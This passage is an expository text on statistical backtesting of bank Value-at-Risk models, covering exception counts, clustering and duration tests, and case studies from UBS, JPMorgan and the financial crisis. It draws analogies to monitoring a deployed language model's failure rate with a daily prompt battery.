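A longer record makes the count more reliable because chance has less effect on the rate of exceptions. Nieppola's thesis, *Backtesting Value-at-Risk Models*, reproduces the ranges of exceptions that Kupiec's test accepts for different sample sizes and VaR levels. Three of these levels are enough to show the pattern.

| VaR level | 255 days | 510 days | 1,000 days |
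|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 to 6 | 2 to 10 | 5 to 16 |
| 95% | 7 to 20 | 17 to 35 | 38 to 64 |
| 90% | 17 to 35 | 39 to 64 | 82 to 119 |

The thesis gives the one-year range as fewer than seven exceptions, without excluding zero. With one year of data, a 99% VaR model can have up to 2.4 times the expected number of exceptions and still pass. With 1,000 days, it can have at most 1.6 times the expected number.

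Campbell cites Kupiec's figures for a model that reports a 97% VaR as if it were a 99% VaR. The test detects this error 65% of the time with one year of data and about 90% of the time with two. (Campbell describes the one-year cut-off as eight exceptions, but the binomial distribution gives 65% for a cut-off of seven and only 50% for eight.) However, using two years of data means the supervisor has to wait longer for a full set of new data.

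The other way to gain power is to use a less extreme limit. In the table above, one year of data is enough to cap a 95% VaR model at 1.6 times the expected number of exceptions, while the same cap for a 99% VaR model takes about four years. Exceptions to a 95% VaR are five times as common, so each year provides more evidence.

Suppose, for example, that returns are normally distributed and a model understates their standard deviation by 19%. Its 99% VaR then covers only 97% of days, and its 95% VaR covers about 91%. Over 255 days, Kupiec's test detects the error 65% of the time at the 99% level and 73% of the time at the 95% level. The false alarm rate also falls, from 9.2% at the 99% level to 4.5% at the 95% level.

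Testing several levels together can improve detection further. Campbell simulated one-year records and sorted the days into four groups: losses beyond the 1% VaR, losses between the 1% and 5% VaR, losses between the 5% and 10% VaR, and everything else. Pearson's Q, a standard test, compared the number of days in each group with the number expected. When the bank understated volatility by 10%, the test detected this in 36% of simulations, against 19% for Kupiec's test at the 99% level. When the bank understated it by 20%, the rates were 86% and 69%. The gain was much smaller for a model that sometimes overstated risk and sometimes understated it. For one common method of this kind, which forecasts from the past year's results, detection rose only from 12% to 15%.

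These gains depend on the less extreme outcomes being relevant. Campbell points out that a bank's model may describe large losses well but ordinary losses badly, and a test at several levels could reject it for faults that matter little to the bank's safety. The Basle Committee accepted that the 99th percentile is harder to estimate reliably than lower ones, but kept it because the capital rules used the same level. The current rules use a second level for individual trading desks. A desk loses the right to use its own model if it has more than 12 exceptions at 99% or more than 30 at 97.5%. Both limits are nearly five times the expected number.

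In the running example, a less extreme daily limit makes detection much more likely. Suppose the failure rate has risen from 2% to 3% and an evaluator looks at 20 daily runs. With the daily limit at 19 failures, three exceptions would put the system in the red zone. An unchanged system would reach the red zone 0.03% of the time, and the changed one 71% of the time. If the evaluator instead counts any day with 16 or more failures as an exception and raises the alarm at six exceptions, the chance of detection rises to 92% and the false alarm rate falls slightly.

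### What a bare count ignores

All these probabilities depend on exceptions being independent, which the Basle Committee names as the main assumption behind the count. If exceptions tend to cluster, a model can still average 2.5 a year, but years with none and years with many both become more common than the binomial distribution implies, so the false alarm rate of 10.8% no longer holds. The count also ignores when exceptions occur, so four in one week are treated the same as four spread over a year. Berkowitz and colleagues note that Kupiec's test cannot detect errors in timing, for which statisticians have devised separate tests.

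The count also does not measure the size of each breach, although the Basle Committee tells supervisors to treat a loss far above VaR as more serious than one just above it. Lopez cites a study by Hendricks in which losses beyond VaR exceeded it by 30 to 40% on average, and by up to 300% in extreme cases.

Lopez proposed a score that includes the size of each exception. An exception adds 1 plus the square of the amount by which the loss exceeded VaR, and other days add nothing. In one simulation, he compared an accurate model with one that kept adjusting its volatility estimate although the true volatility was constant. The accurate model had the better score in 76% of trials, but it did better on a simple count of exceptions in only 55%.

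The exception count discards information, but it needs very few assumptions. An accurate 99% VaR has exceptions on 1% of days whatever the distribution of profits and losses, so a supervisor can calculate the probability of any count without knowing that distribution. It is harder to decide when Lopez's score is too high, because the supervisor has to assume a distribution. As Campbell explains, a high score could mean that either the risk model or this assumption is wrong.

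This trade-off is less attractive for a language model, because the baseline already provides an expected distribution of failures. A day with 19 failures and a day with 200 both count as one exception, although the evaluator knows both numbers. Over 20 runs, an unchanged system should fail on about 200 of the 10,000 responses, with a standard deviation of 14 if failures are independent. A system whose failure rate has risen to 3% should fail on about 300. An alarm at 250 total failures would catch this change more than 99% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 0.03%. At the same false alarm rate, counting exceptions would catch it only 71% of the time.

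Checking only the total can also miss a brief fault. If a fault raised the failure rate to 10% for a single day, it would add about 40 failures, usually leaving the total below 250. But that day's 50 failures would be far above the daily limit.

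## What if the exceptions come together?

Imagine two banks that each had ten exceptions in 250 trading days. Scatter Bank's were spread throughout the year, never on consecutive days, while Streak Bank's came on ten trading days in a row. Both banks are in the red zone with a Kupiec statistic of 12.96, but their models probably have different faults. Scatter Bank's VaR seems to have been too low all year. Streak Bank's may have been about right for the other 240 days but failed to rise when markets became more volatile.

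The timing of exceptions matters for a bank's safety as well as for diagnosis. Campbell argues that a string of large, unexpected losses may be harder to recover from than a larger number of them spread over time. In his view, four exceptions in a row could be a worse sign than eight spread evenly, although only the eight would raise the bank's capital requirement.

### What follows an exception

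If a 99% VaR model is accurate, each day has a 1% chance of an exception, whatever happened the day before. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, proposed a way to check this. Take the daily scores of 1 and 0, and let $T_{ij}$ be the number of days with score $j$ that came directly after a day with score $i$. $T_{01}$, for example, counts the exceptions that followed an ordinary day. The rates of exceptions after an ordinary day, after an exception, and overall are

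$$\pi_{01} = \frac{T_{01}}{T_{00}+T_{01}}, \qquad \pi_{11} = \frac{T_{11}}{T_{10}+T_{11}}, \qquad \pi = \frac{T_{01}+T_{11}}{T_{00}+T_{01}+T_{10}+T_{11}}.$$

The independence statistic measures how much better two separate rates fit the record than a single rate does:

$$LR_{ind} = 2\ln\left[\frac{(1-\pi_{01})^{T_{00}}\,\pi_{01}^{T_{01}}\,(1-\pi_{11})^{T_{10}}\,\pi_{11}^{T_{11}}}{(1-\pi)^{T_{00}+T_{10}}\,\pi^{T_{01}+T_{11}}}\right].$$

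A year of 250 days contains 249 pairs of consecutive days. If neither bank's year began or ended with an exception, Scatter Bank has $T_{00}=229$, $T_{01}=10$, $T_{10}=10$ and $T_{11}=0$. Exceptions followed 4.2% of its ordinary days and none of its exceptions. The statistic is 0.84, well below the usual threshold of 3.84. Streak Bank has $T_{00}=238$, $T_{01}=1$, $T_{10}=1$ and $T_{11}=9$. Exceptions followed 0.4% of its ordinary days and 90% of its exceptions, which gives a statistic of 64.4.

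Adding Kupiec's coverage statistic to the independence statistic gives a joint test of conditional coverage, $LR_{cc} = LR_{uc} + LR_{ind}$. Its large-sample threshold at the 5% level is 5.99.

| Record over 250 days | Coverage | Independence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four exceptions, none adjacent | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Four in a row | 0.77 | 23.49 | 24.26 |
| Eight, none adjacent | 7.73 | 0.53 | 8.26 |
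| Ten, none adjacent | 12.96 | 0.84 | 13.79 |
| Ten in a row | 12.96 | 64.44 | 77.40 |

With ten exceptions, the joint test rejects both banks' models, as would a test of the count alone. Timing changes the result when there are only four. A bank with four exceptions in a row stays in the green zone and passes Kupiec's test, but it fails the joint test by a wide margin. Its score is also well above that of a bank with eight separate exceptions, which agrees with Campbell's ranking.

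When exceptions are few, a single adjacent pair can decide the result. Lopez gives two simulated years with three exceptions each, whose joint scores are 0.17 and 5.52. The scores differ only because two exceptions in the higher-scoring year fell on neighbouring days. Lopez rejects the model that scored 5.52 because its score exceeds 5.02, a threshold he obtained by simulating 250-day records. The model would pass under the large-sample threshold, but over 250 days that threshold rejects only 1.1% of accurate models instead of the intended 5%.

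Three exceptions placed at random in a year include an adjacent pair about 2.4% of the time, so Lopez's pair suggests clustering. With ten exceptions, the chance rises to 31%. One pair among ten is therefore weak evidence, and the independence statistic for that record is only 0.7.

The joint test can also be worse than the independence test at detecting clustered exceptions. Campbell simulated a 95% VaR model with the right number of exceptions but the wrong timing, with a 20% chance of an exception after an exception and a 4.2% chance otherwise. Over one year, the independence test detected the fault 56% of the time and the joint test 50%.

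### Dependence that skips a day

Suppose Streak Bank's ten exceptions had instead fallen on every other day, so that all ten came within 19 days. No exception would directly follow another, and the four transition counts would be the same as Scatter Bank's. The independence statistic would again be 0.84. Christoffersen's test compares each day only with the day before, so it can't distinguish this cluster from ten exceptions scattered over a year.

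Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, look at the number of days between exceptions instead. If a model is accurate, the chance that the next exception comes exactly $d$ days after the last is $(1-p)^{d-1}p$, where $p$ is the stated exception rate. For an accurate 99% VaR, the average gap is 100 days, and the chance of an exception tomorrow is 1% whether the last one was yesterday or six months ago. If exceptions cluster, there are too many very short gaps and too many very long ones.

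To test for this, Christoffersen and Pelletier fit a Weibull distribution to the gaps, in which the chance of an exception after $D$ days without one is proportional to $D^{\,b-1}$. This chance is constant when $b=1$, as it should be. When $b$ is below 1, it is highest just after an exception and then declines. The test compares the fit at $b=1$ with the fit at the best value of $b$. For the ten exceptions on alternate days, the best value is about 0.4 and the statistic is 17.4, so this test easily detects the cluster that Christoffersen's misses.

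A year contains few exceptions and therefore few gaps, so Christoffersen and Pelletier use simulation instead of large-sample thresholds. They simulate 9,999 records in which exceptions occur independently at the promised rate, and count how many score as high as the real record. An evaluator of a language model could do the same with the battery's known exception rate.

Engle and Manganelli (1999), in *CAViaR*, go further and ask whether anything known beforehand could have predicted the exceptions. In their extreme example, a bank chooses 1% of days at random and reports an absurdly low VaR on those days and an absurdly high one on all others. Its exceptions occur at the right rate and are independent of one another, so it passes tests of both count and clustering. But anyone who sees the day's VaR knows almost for certain whether an exception is coming.

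Their dynamic quantile test subtracts the promised rate from each day's score, so that $Hit_t = I_t - p$, and then runs a regression on past values and the current VaR:

$$Hit_t = \delta_0 + \delta_1 Hit_{t-1} + \dots + \delta_k Hit_{t-k} + \delta_{k+1}\mathrm{VaR}_t + u_t.$$

For an accurate model every coefficient should be zero. If $X$ is the table of predictors, with a row for each day and a column for each coefficient, the test statistic is

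$$DQ = \frac{\hat\delta' X'X \hat\delta}{p(1-p)}.$$

In large samples, the test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are coefficients. The constant $\delta_0$ detects a wrong exception rate, the lagged terms detect clustering over several days, and the VaR term detects the trick in the example. Engle and Manganelli note that other predictors can be added, such as an indicator for each calendar year.

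### How well the tests work in one year

Berkowitz and colleagues compared these tests using simulated profits and losses modelled on four real trading desks. The simulated banks calculated VaR from the past 250 days of results. This common method reacts slowly when volatility changes, so most of the error was in the timing of the exceptions. The figures below show the percentage of faulty models each test detected over 250 days at the 99% level. Every test had a false alarm rate of 10%, so a figure near 10 is no better than chance.

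| Test | Desk 1 | Desk 2 | Desk 3 | Desk 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception count alone | 13 | 21 | 7 | 21 |
| Next-day dependence, joint test | 19 | 21 | 7 | 23 |
| Gaps, Weibull | 14 | 14 | 8 | 16 |
| Gaps, whole days | 33 | 37 | 14 | 41 |
| Dynamic quantile, adapted for yes-or-no data | 42 | 45 | 33 | 47 |

Even the best test misses more than half of the faulty models. A longer record helps the dynamic quantile test, which detects 62 to 74% of faulty models after 1,500 days. Christoffersen's joint test still detects no more than about 20%, because the dependence in these records extends well beyond the next day.

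The weak results for the Weibull test differ from those of Christoffersen and Pelletier, who found it better than the next-day test in almost every comparison. However, their shortest records had 500 days, and they discarded any record with fewer than two exceptions. With 1,250 days and a 95% VaR, the Weibull test detected 65% of their faulty models and the next-day test 30%. With 500 days and a 99% VaR, the two tests were almost level in the same set of simulations, at 10.4% and 9.9%. Berkowitz and colleagues used 250-day records, and about 30% of these had too few exceptions for the Weibull test to produce a result.

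Part of the problem is that the Weibull distribution treats time as continuous, although exceptions come on whole days. Haas, in *Improved duration-based backtesting of value-at-risk*, replaced it with a discrete version for this reason. The whole-day test in the table is also discrete and does much better.

These tests would have even fewer exceptions to analyse in a language model's daily battery, because an unchanged system produces fewer than an accurate bank model. The dynamic quantile test would also lose one of its predictors, because the battery's limit is 19 every day, whereas VaR changes. The evaluator would have to supply other predictors, such as the time since the last release or the server load.

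### Using the size of every result

Tests of timing still record only whether each day had an exception. Lopez's score also takes into account the size of each exception. To decide when a score is too high, he suggests assuming a distribution of returns, simulating 1,000 years from it, and looking more closely at any bank whose score is above, say, the 80th percentile of the simulated scores.

Lopez's own example shows how this can mislead. In one simulated year, an accurate model had a single exception, but the loss exceeded VaR by about 120%. The model passed the tests of count and timing, but its score was at the 96th percentile. The loss deserved attention even though the model was sound. In another year, the accurate model had two exceptions, and its score was at the 54th percentile of the true distribution. When Lopez assumed normally distributed returns instead, the same score was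 at the 83rd percentile, high enough to trigger a review.

Berkowitz (1998), in *Evaluating the Forecasts of Risk Models*, uses the ordinary days too. The bank has to supply its whole forecast distribution each day, not just VaR. The test then takes three steps:

1. Find the probability that the forecast gave to a result as low as the actual one or lower. If the forecasts are right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
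2. Convert each probability into the matching value of a standard normal distribution, $z_t$. A probability of 50% becomes 0, and one of 1% becomes −2.33.
3. Fit the equation $z_t - \mu = \rho\,(z_{t-1} - \mu) + g_t$, and test whether the mean $\mu$ is 0, the variance of $g_t$ is 1, and the day-to-day dependence $\rho$ is 0.

In one simulation, the risk model used a crude approximation to the prices of options. With 250 observations, Berkowitz's test rejected the model 92% of the time. At the 99% level, neither of the exception tests, Kupiec's and Christoffersen's, rejected it once in 1,000 trials. When the model had a subtler fault, ignoring changes in volatility, Berkowitz's test rejected it 46% of the time and the exception tests 6 or 7%. These figures slightly overstate how well Berkowitz's test performs, because it also rejected about 10% of correct models when it should have rejected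 5%.

A version that uses only the sizes of losses beyond VaR did about as well on the crude approximation but noticeably worse on the changes in volatility. It suits a supervisor who does not want to penalise a bank for errors in forecasting ordinary days.

For a language model, the baseline already supplies the forecast distribution. Failure counts are whole numbers, so the first step needs a small adjustment. The method can find changes that a total over the same period would miss. Suppose one update lowers the failure rate to 1.6% for six months and another raises it to 2.4% for the next six. The year's total would look normal, but days with few failures would tend to cluster, as would days with many. The correlation between neighbouring days would be about 0.3, which over 250 days is more than four standard errors above zero.

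### A run of exceptions after a release

Two exceptions on consecutive days are already strong evidence that a deployed language model has changed. If days are independent, an unchanged system in the running example has about a 1% chance of producing such a pair in a year. A system whose failure rate has doubled to 4% has a 77% chance of producing one within five days.

A run that begins just after a release suggests that one change caused all the exceptions. It doesn't prove that the model changed, since an update to an AI judge could produce the same run.

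Ten exceptions scattered over a year suggest instead that the limit was too tight from the start. If the system's true failure rate at validation was 2.4% rather than 2%, it would exceed the limit on about nine days a year without changing. An error of that size is quite possible, because an estimate based on ten runs of the battery has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points even if all the responses are independent. When exceptions are scattered like this, the evaluator should measure the baseline again rather than search for a fault.

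Scattered exceptions do not rule out drift, though. A lasting rise from 2% to 2.4% after an update would also produce occasional exceptions, few of them on consecutive days. The date the exceptions begin distinguishes such a rise from a bad limit. If a release came halfway through the year and all ten exceptions followed it, chance would be a poor explanation, because ten random dates would all fall in the second half only about one time in 1,000. An evaluator can test this formally by adding an indicator for each release to Engle and Manganelli's regression, as they do for calendar years.

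### A fault that follows a few users

Checking whether exceptions cluster over time doesn't help if the fault never shows up in the daily total. For example, Anthropic's misrouting fault of August 2025 affected few requests at first, but it affected the same users repeatedly.

Suppose an evaluator sends the 500 daily prompts through 50 user accounts, ten from each, and keeps the same accounts every day. A fault then raises the failure rate of one account from 2% to 10% and leaves the other 49 unchanged. The expected total rises only from 10 failures a day to 10.8, and the daily chance of an exception from 0.7% to 1.4%. In 20 days there would most likely be no exceptions at all, so neither the count nor any test of timing would be likely to reveal the fault. The total number of failures over the 20 days would help little more, because it would rise only from about 200 to 216, with a standard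 deviation of 14.

Grouping the same responses by account makes the fault obvious. Over 20 days, about four of each account's 200 responses should fail, but the affected account would have about 20 failures. An alarm for any account with 14 or more failures would catch the fault 94% of the time, and the chance of a false alarm across the 50 accounts would be about 0.3%.

Christoffersen's test would not detect that the failures cluster in one account, even if the evaluator applied it within each account, because the failures are still scattered within that account. Across all accounts, the chance of a failure directly after another failure would be 2.7%, compared with 2.2% overall, a difference too small to detect in 10,000 responses.

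Banks have a similar reason to look at trading desks separately. Berkowitz and colleagues found that one of the four real desks they studied passed every test based on its own record, but failed when they used the VaR forecasts of all four desks to predict its exceptions.

The method works only if the fault reaches one of the test accounts. If it affects 0.8% of users, a test with 50 accounts would miss it about two times in three. Spreading the battery over 500 accounts, with one prompt each per day, would almost certainly include an affected account, but that account would receive only 20 prompts in 20 days and fail about two of them. About 30 of the 500 accounts would fail at least two by chance. To find a fault this rare, the evaluator needs many accounts and many prompts for each, which means a much larger battery.

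## How well did backtesting work for banks?

In calm markets, large banks have usually had far fewer exceptions than a 99% VaR should produce. When markets became turbulent, the same banks often had several within weeks. Backtests revealed faulty models, but usually only after the losses had begun.

### Sixteen exceptions at six banks

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, obtained the daily VaR and trading results of six large US banks, mostly for January 1998 to March 2000. The 3,640 daily records contained 16 exceptions, whereas accurate models would have produced about 36. Fourteen of the 16 came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed. Accurate models would have produced about four in those three months. The other 3,255 records contained two exceptions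 instead of about 33.

The Basel zones would have detected little of this. Only one of the six banks had five exceptions within a year, enough to enter the amber zone. Another had just three in the whole period and would have stayed green, although its losses on those days exceeded VaR by an average of 5.8 standard deviations of its daily results.

Berkowitz and O'Brien give several reasons for the excess caution. The banks' trading results included fees, which are almost always positive, but their VaR did not. The rules required some banks to add up the VaRs of separate portfolios, as if all of them would have their worst day together. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average profit from its results, as a rough correction for fees, the overall exception rate rose to about 1%. It hardly changed at the three most cautious banks, which had less experience of modelling. Manganelli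 (2001), in *Comments on “How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?”*, answered the title's question with "very inaccurate!" and added that supervisors penalise only errors in one direction.

Canadian banks were even more cautious. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Perignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) found two exceptions in 7,354 trading days at the six largest banks, where 74 were expected. It estimated that the banks had overstated VaR by 19% to 79%.

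An inflated limit makes a backtest less sensitive. If a bank's VaR is 50% too high, its risk can grow by half before exceptions reach their normal rate. An evaluator of a language model would have the same problem if they set the limit too high. In the running example, a day with a doubled failure rate has a 62% chance of reaching 19 failures but only about a 15% chance of reaching 25.

Including fees in the results has a similar effect. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their models against results that included fees and income from trading within the day, and that this could lead supervisors to accept faulty models. Basel rules that took effect in 2013 excluded such income from the test. It would be a comparable mistake to set a language model's limit using hard prompts and then add easy ones to the daily battery.

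### UBS before and after August 2007

UBS, the Swiss bank, had no exceptions for more than eight years, over which an accurate model would have had about 20. It then had 16 in the third quarter of 2007, which FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter* describes as the bank's first since 1998. Credit Suisse had seven that quarter, after two in the first half of the year. Bear Stearns, an American investment bank, had ten, but it used a 95% VaR, for which about three a quarter would be normal.

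Much of UBS's trouble came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities backed by pools of debt, in this case mostly American mortgages. UBS packaged and sold CDOs, but it kept about $50 billion of the "super senior" portions, which were the last to bear losses and had the highest credit rating. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the bank regarded these holdings as "VaR neutral", so they did not appear in its key risk reports. Reports to senior managers also left out positions that UBS considered hedged, even when the hedge covered only the first 2 to 4% of losses.

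The bank did not understand the size of its exposure until early August 2007. By the middle of 2008 it had written down about $42.8 billion, roughly half of it on the super senior CDOs. The exceptions began in the same quarter that the bank discovered the size of its exposure. They gave no earlier warning because a position missing from VaR has no effect on a backtest until it loses money.

Stress tests, which estimate losses in imagined crises, might have revealed risks that VaR missed. UBS ran them, but based the shocks on past statistics and rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission attributes UBS's losses to a combination of weaknesses, including poor oversight of growth and too much trust in credit ratings, so a better VaR model alone would probably not have prevented them.

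The exceptions of 2007 did not lead to a quick repair either. UBS (2009) reports 25 exceptions in the fourth quarter of 2008, or about two trading days in five, but only two in the next quarter. The bank credits better representation of risks in its model and an update to its five years of market data, which added the turbulence of late 2008. Its average one-day VaR fell slightly, from 141 million to 133 million Swiss francs, so the improvement did not come simply from a higher VaR. UBS was also cutting its positions and markets were calming a little, and either could have reduced the number of exceptions even if the model had not changed.

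### Slow updating in the financial crisis

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) studies daily records from five large US banks and dates the start of the crisis to June 2007. For the four banks with comparable pre-crisis figures, the records show how far VaR lagged behind the losses.

| Bank | Exception rate before the crisis | Exception rate in the crisis | Average VaR, crisis relative to before | Loss exceeded on 1% of days, crisis relative to before |
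|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 2.3 times | 6.7 times |
| 2 | 0% | 10.0% | 2.2 times | 59 times |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 2.3 times | 5.4 times |
| 4 | 0% | 5.1% | 1.9 times | 22 times |

The fifth bank had exceptions on 2.7% of days during the crisis. Over 250 days, these rates would put two of the banks in the amber zone and three in the red.

Three of the five banks calculated VaR by historical simulation, which applies past market moves to today's positions and finds the loss that only the worst 1% of them would exceed. The five banks' samples of past moves covered one to five years, and the banks added new data about a month late on average, so the samples changed slowly. Suppose a bank uses the latest 750 trading days, its results are normally distributed, and their standard deviation suddenly doubles. VaR should also double. After 60 trading days, however, only 8% of the sample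 comes from the new conditions, VaR has risen by 17%, and losses still exceed it on almost 9% of days. After 250 days, VaR has risen by 62%, and losses exceed it on 3% of days.

The bank in this example would have its fifth exception after about nine weeks on average. A backtest can therefore detect slow updating reasonably well, but only after the losses have occurred. Tests for clustering can add evidence, and for most of the five banks they rejected the hypothesis that exceptions during the crisis were independent.

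Banks need a VaR that follows the market, but evaluators of language models should keep the baseline fixed until someone validates a new version. A limit recalculated from recent test runs would gradually rise with the failure rate and hide the drift.

O'Brien and Szerszen produced better forecasts by estimating VaR from each bank's past profits and losses with a GARCH model, which raises its estimate of volatility soon after a large gain or loss. These VaRs had fewer exceptions than the banks' own in the crisis, and the exceptions did not cluster. The GARCH VaRs were still too low, though, and they tended to rise too much after a single extreme day. At most of the banks, the bank's own VaR also correlated better with the size of the next day's profit or loss, probably because it used the bank's current positions.

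GARCH had a smaller advantage in 1998. Berkowitz and O'Brien's GARCH model had 43 exceptions over the whole sample, close to the expected 36, but 20 of them fell between August and October 1998, when the banks' own models had 14. The GARCH model was more accurate on average, with a lower VaR at five of the six banks, but its exceptions still clustered.

An average exception rate over a long period can look right even if VaR was too low at some times and too high at others. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng) reports an average of 0.62 exceptions per quarter for 15 large global banks from 2002 to 2012. That is close to the roughly 0.63 that a 99% VaR should produce, although the period includes the financial crisis. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) found that the exception rate over the full period did not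 differ significantly from 1% at four of its five banks, and that VaR became too cautious again after the crisis.

### A new model at JPMorgan

In early 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, was quickly expanding a large portfolio of credit derivatives. The value of these contracts depends on the risk that companies default. In January the office's VaR rose so much that the whole bank exceeded its internal VaR limit for several days. At the end of the month the office adopted a new VaR model, which cut its reported VaR by about half.

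The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described the case in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012, and it eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. The bank returned to the old model in May and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

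Part of the reduction came from a spreadsheet error, which JPMorgan's task force reported in 2013. The spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new values, when the designer had meant to divide by their average. A rise from 100 to 110 therefore counted as 4.8% instead of 9.5%, and the measured volatility was half what it should have been. The office had wanted a new model because it thought the old one overstated risk, so it expected a lower figure.

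Even under favourable assumptions, a backtest of the halved VaR would have reached the amber zone only at about the time the trading ended. If the old figure was right and results were normally distributed, losses would exceed half of a 99% VaR on about 12% of days. The fifth exception, which starts the amber zone, would then come after 41 trading days on average. The office's head ordered her traders to stop on 23 March, 39 trading days after the new model took effect.

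In practice it would probably have taken longer. Supervisors count exceptions for a bank's trading as a whole, so other results can mask one portfolio's losses. The traders had also valued their positions too favourably, which concealed more than $400 million of losses by mid-March. Backtests use the results that a bank records, so they would not have included those losses.

More generally, Begley and colleagues point out that banks' discretion over their models gives them considerable room to under-report risk. The provider of a language model would have similar room if it could choose the judge and the baseline for its own tests. A simple way to guard against this is to run the old and new judges on the same responses for a while. At JPMorgan, comparing the two VaR models on the same portfolio would have shown the halving on the first day, with no need to wait for exceptions.

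### From March 2020 to 2024

When the pandemic hit markets in March 2020, banks in many countries had exceptions within the same few weeks. Under the normal rules, these would have raised capital requirements just as governments wanted banks to keep lending. In April the European Central Bank offset the increase by lowering a part of the requirement that it sets by judgement. The Bank of England let banks offset it by reducing a separate capital charge. In June the European Union allowed supervisors to disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from faults in a bank's model.

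Supervisors had a good argument for this relief. A sudden shock can cause exceptions even at a bank with a reasonable model, and when many banks have exceptions at the same time, the market is a more likely cause than a separate fault at each bank. But a model that adjusts too slowly also fails mainly in turbulent markets. If supervisors excuse exceptions during turbulence, and cautious models produce almost none at other times, the number of exceptions seldom has any consequences.

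After the shock, exceptions became rare again. *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes*, an article on Risk.net, tracks about three dozen banks that report their results to US regulators. From the second quarter of 2020 to the third quarter of 2021, the banks together had at most seven exceptions a quarter. From the end of 2021 to early 2023, as interest rates rose and Russia invaded Ukraine, they had between 10 and 30 a quarter.

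If their 99% VaRs are accurate, 36 banks should have about 23 exceptions between them in a quarter of 63 trading days. The range of 10 to 30 is therefore close to normal, although the article presents these higher counts as a sign that the models were performing poorly. The earlier maximum of seven is suspiciously low. One likely reason is that the sharp price moves of March 2020 were still in the banks' data and kept their VaRs high.

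The total also doesn't show how banks differed. In the second quarter of 2022, 14 of the 36 banks had all 30 exceptions. If the exceptions had fallen at random, about 20 banks would have had at least one, so some models were probably worse than others even though the total was unremarkable. In the last quarter of 2024, 12 banks had a total of 15 exceptions, again fewer than expected from accurate models.

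UBS had four exceptions in 2021, according to *UBS incurred a VAR breach in Q4*, and a fifth within 12 months would have raised its capital requirement. But an accurate model has about a one in ten chance of reaching five in a year, so neither four nor five would have been strong evidence about the model's accuracy.

### What the count could detect

The episodes involve four different faults, and an exception count is not equally good at detecting them.

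| Fault | Example | What an exception count could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Data from a calm period | UBS before August 2007 | Nothing while the calm lasted, then many exceptions within a quarter |
| Slow updating | US banks from June 2007 | A cluster of exceptions, typically within two or three months of the change |
| A model chosen for its low output | JPMorgan, 2012 | A halved VaR after about two months, if the bank recorded its losses correctly |
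| Losses far beyond VaR | Two US banks in the crisis | One exception for each loss, whatever its size |

The losses in the last row were extreme. At two of the five banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied, the largest loss exceeded VaR by about 26 and 38 times each bank's average VaR during the crisis. Supervisors can take the size of a loss into account, but only after it has happened.

*Exceptions to the rule*, another Risk.net article, draws the harsher conclusion from the crisis that exceptions "cannot be used to predict bank failures or distress". This is true, but backtests were not designed to do that. Counting exceptions checks calibration, which means whether losses exceed the forecast as often as they should. A bank with a well-calibrated VaR can still fail because of bad loans, a run on its deposits or one enormous trading loss. As checks of calibration, the backtests of 2007 and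 2008 worked, since they showed clearly that many VaR forecasts had become too low.

The defence is sound but incomplete, because the models were also badly calibrated before the crisis, when their VaRs were too high. UBS's record of no exceptions could have prompted someone to ask what its VaR was measuring, but the Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that the bank had been overconfident in its risk controls.

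The same distinction applies to a language model. If the daily battery produces exceptions at the expected rate, the system's failure rate on those prompts has probably not changed much. That result does not predict whether the system will cause a serious accident.

### Why capital moved to expected shortfall

In 2012 the Basel Committee proposed to base capital on expected shortfall instead of VaR, because VaR ignores the size of the losses beyond it. The Committee adopted the change in its 2016 rules. Expected shortfall at the 97.5% level is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, or equivalently the average of every VaR from the 97.5% level upwards:

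$$\mathrm{ES}_{97.5\%} = \frac{1}{0.025}\int_{0}^{0.025} \mathrm{VaR}_{1-u}\,du.$$

For normally distributed results, a 97.5% expected shortfall is almost the same as a 99% VaR. The €1 million portfolio of shares described earlier, with a daily standard deviation of €10,000, has a 99% VaR of €23,300 and a 97.5% expected shortfall of €23,400. If the portfolio instead lost €240,000 on one day in 250, on average, its VaR would rise by only 8%, to about €25,100, but its expected shortfall would rise to about €58,600. A capital requirement based on expected shortfall would therefore increase much more in response to this risk than one based on VaR.

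The new rules also address the problem of calm data by requiring banks to calculate expected shortfall for a period of severe market stress. This can keep capital high in quiet years, but the resulting capital figure does not forecast tomorrow's loss. The rules kept VaR for backtesting, and banks calculate it for trading desks from the latest 12 months of data.

VaR is much easier to check than expected shortfall, because an accurate VaR model has a known rate of exceptions. Expected shortfall at the 97.5% level is an average over losses that occur only about six times a year. In the example, there is a 37% chance that a year's record contains no loss of €240,000, the event that accounts for most of the expected shortfall. Statisticians have devised tests of expected shortfall, but these need the sizes of the losses beyond VaR and usually an assumption about how such losses are distributed.

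Before the crisis, O'Brien and Szerszen's estimates of expected shortfall were fairly close to the average loss on days with exceptions. During the crisis, the estimates were much too low, and different methods gave widely different estimates for the two banks with the most extreme losses. O'Brien and Szerszen cite Yamai and Yoshiba, who found that estimating expected shortfall as accurately as VaR requires a larger sample, especially when extreme losses are common.

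The change therefore gave supervisors a better but harder-to-verify measure of severe losses. Some countries have also been slow to adopt it. At the end of 2024, banks in the United States still used VaR for their capital requirements because regulators had delayed the new rules.

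## What should count as an exception for a language model?

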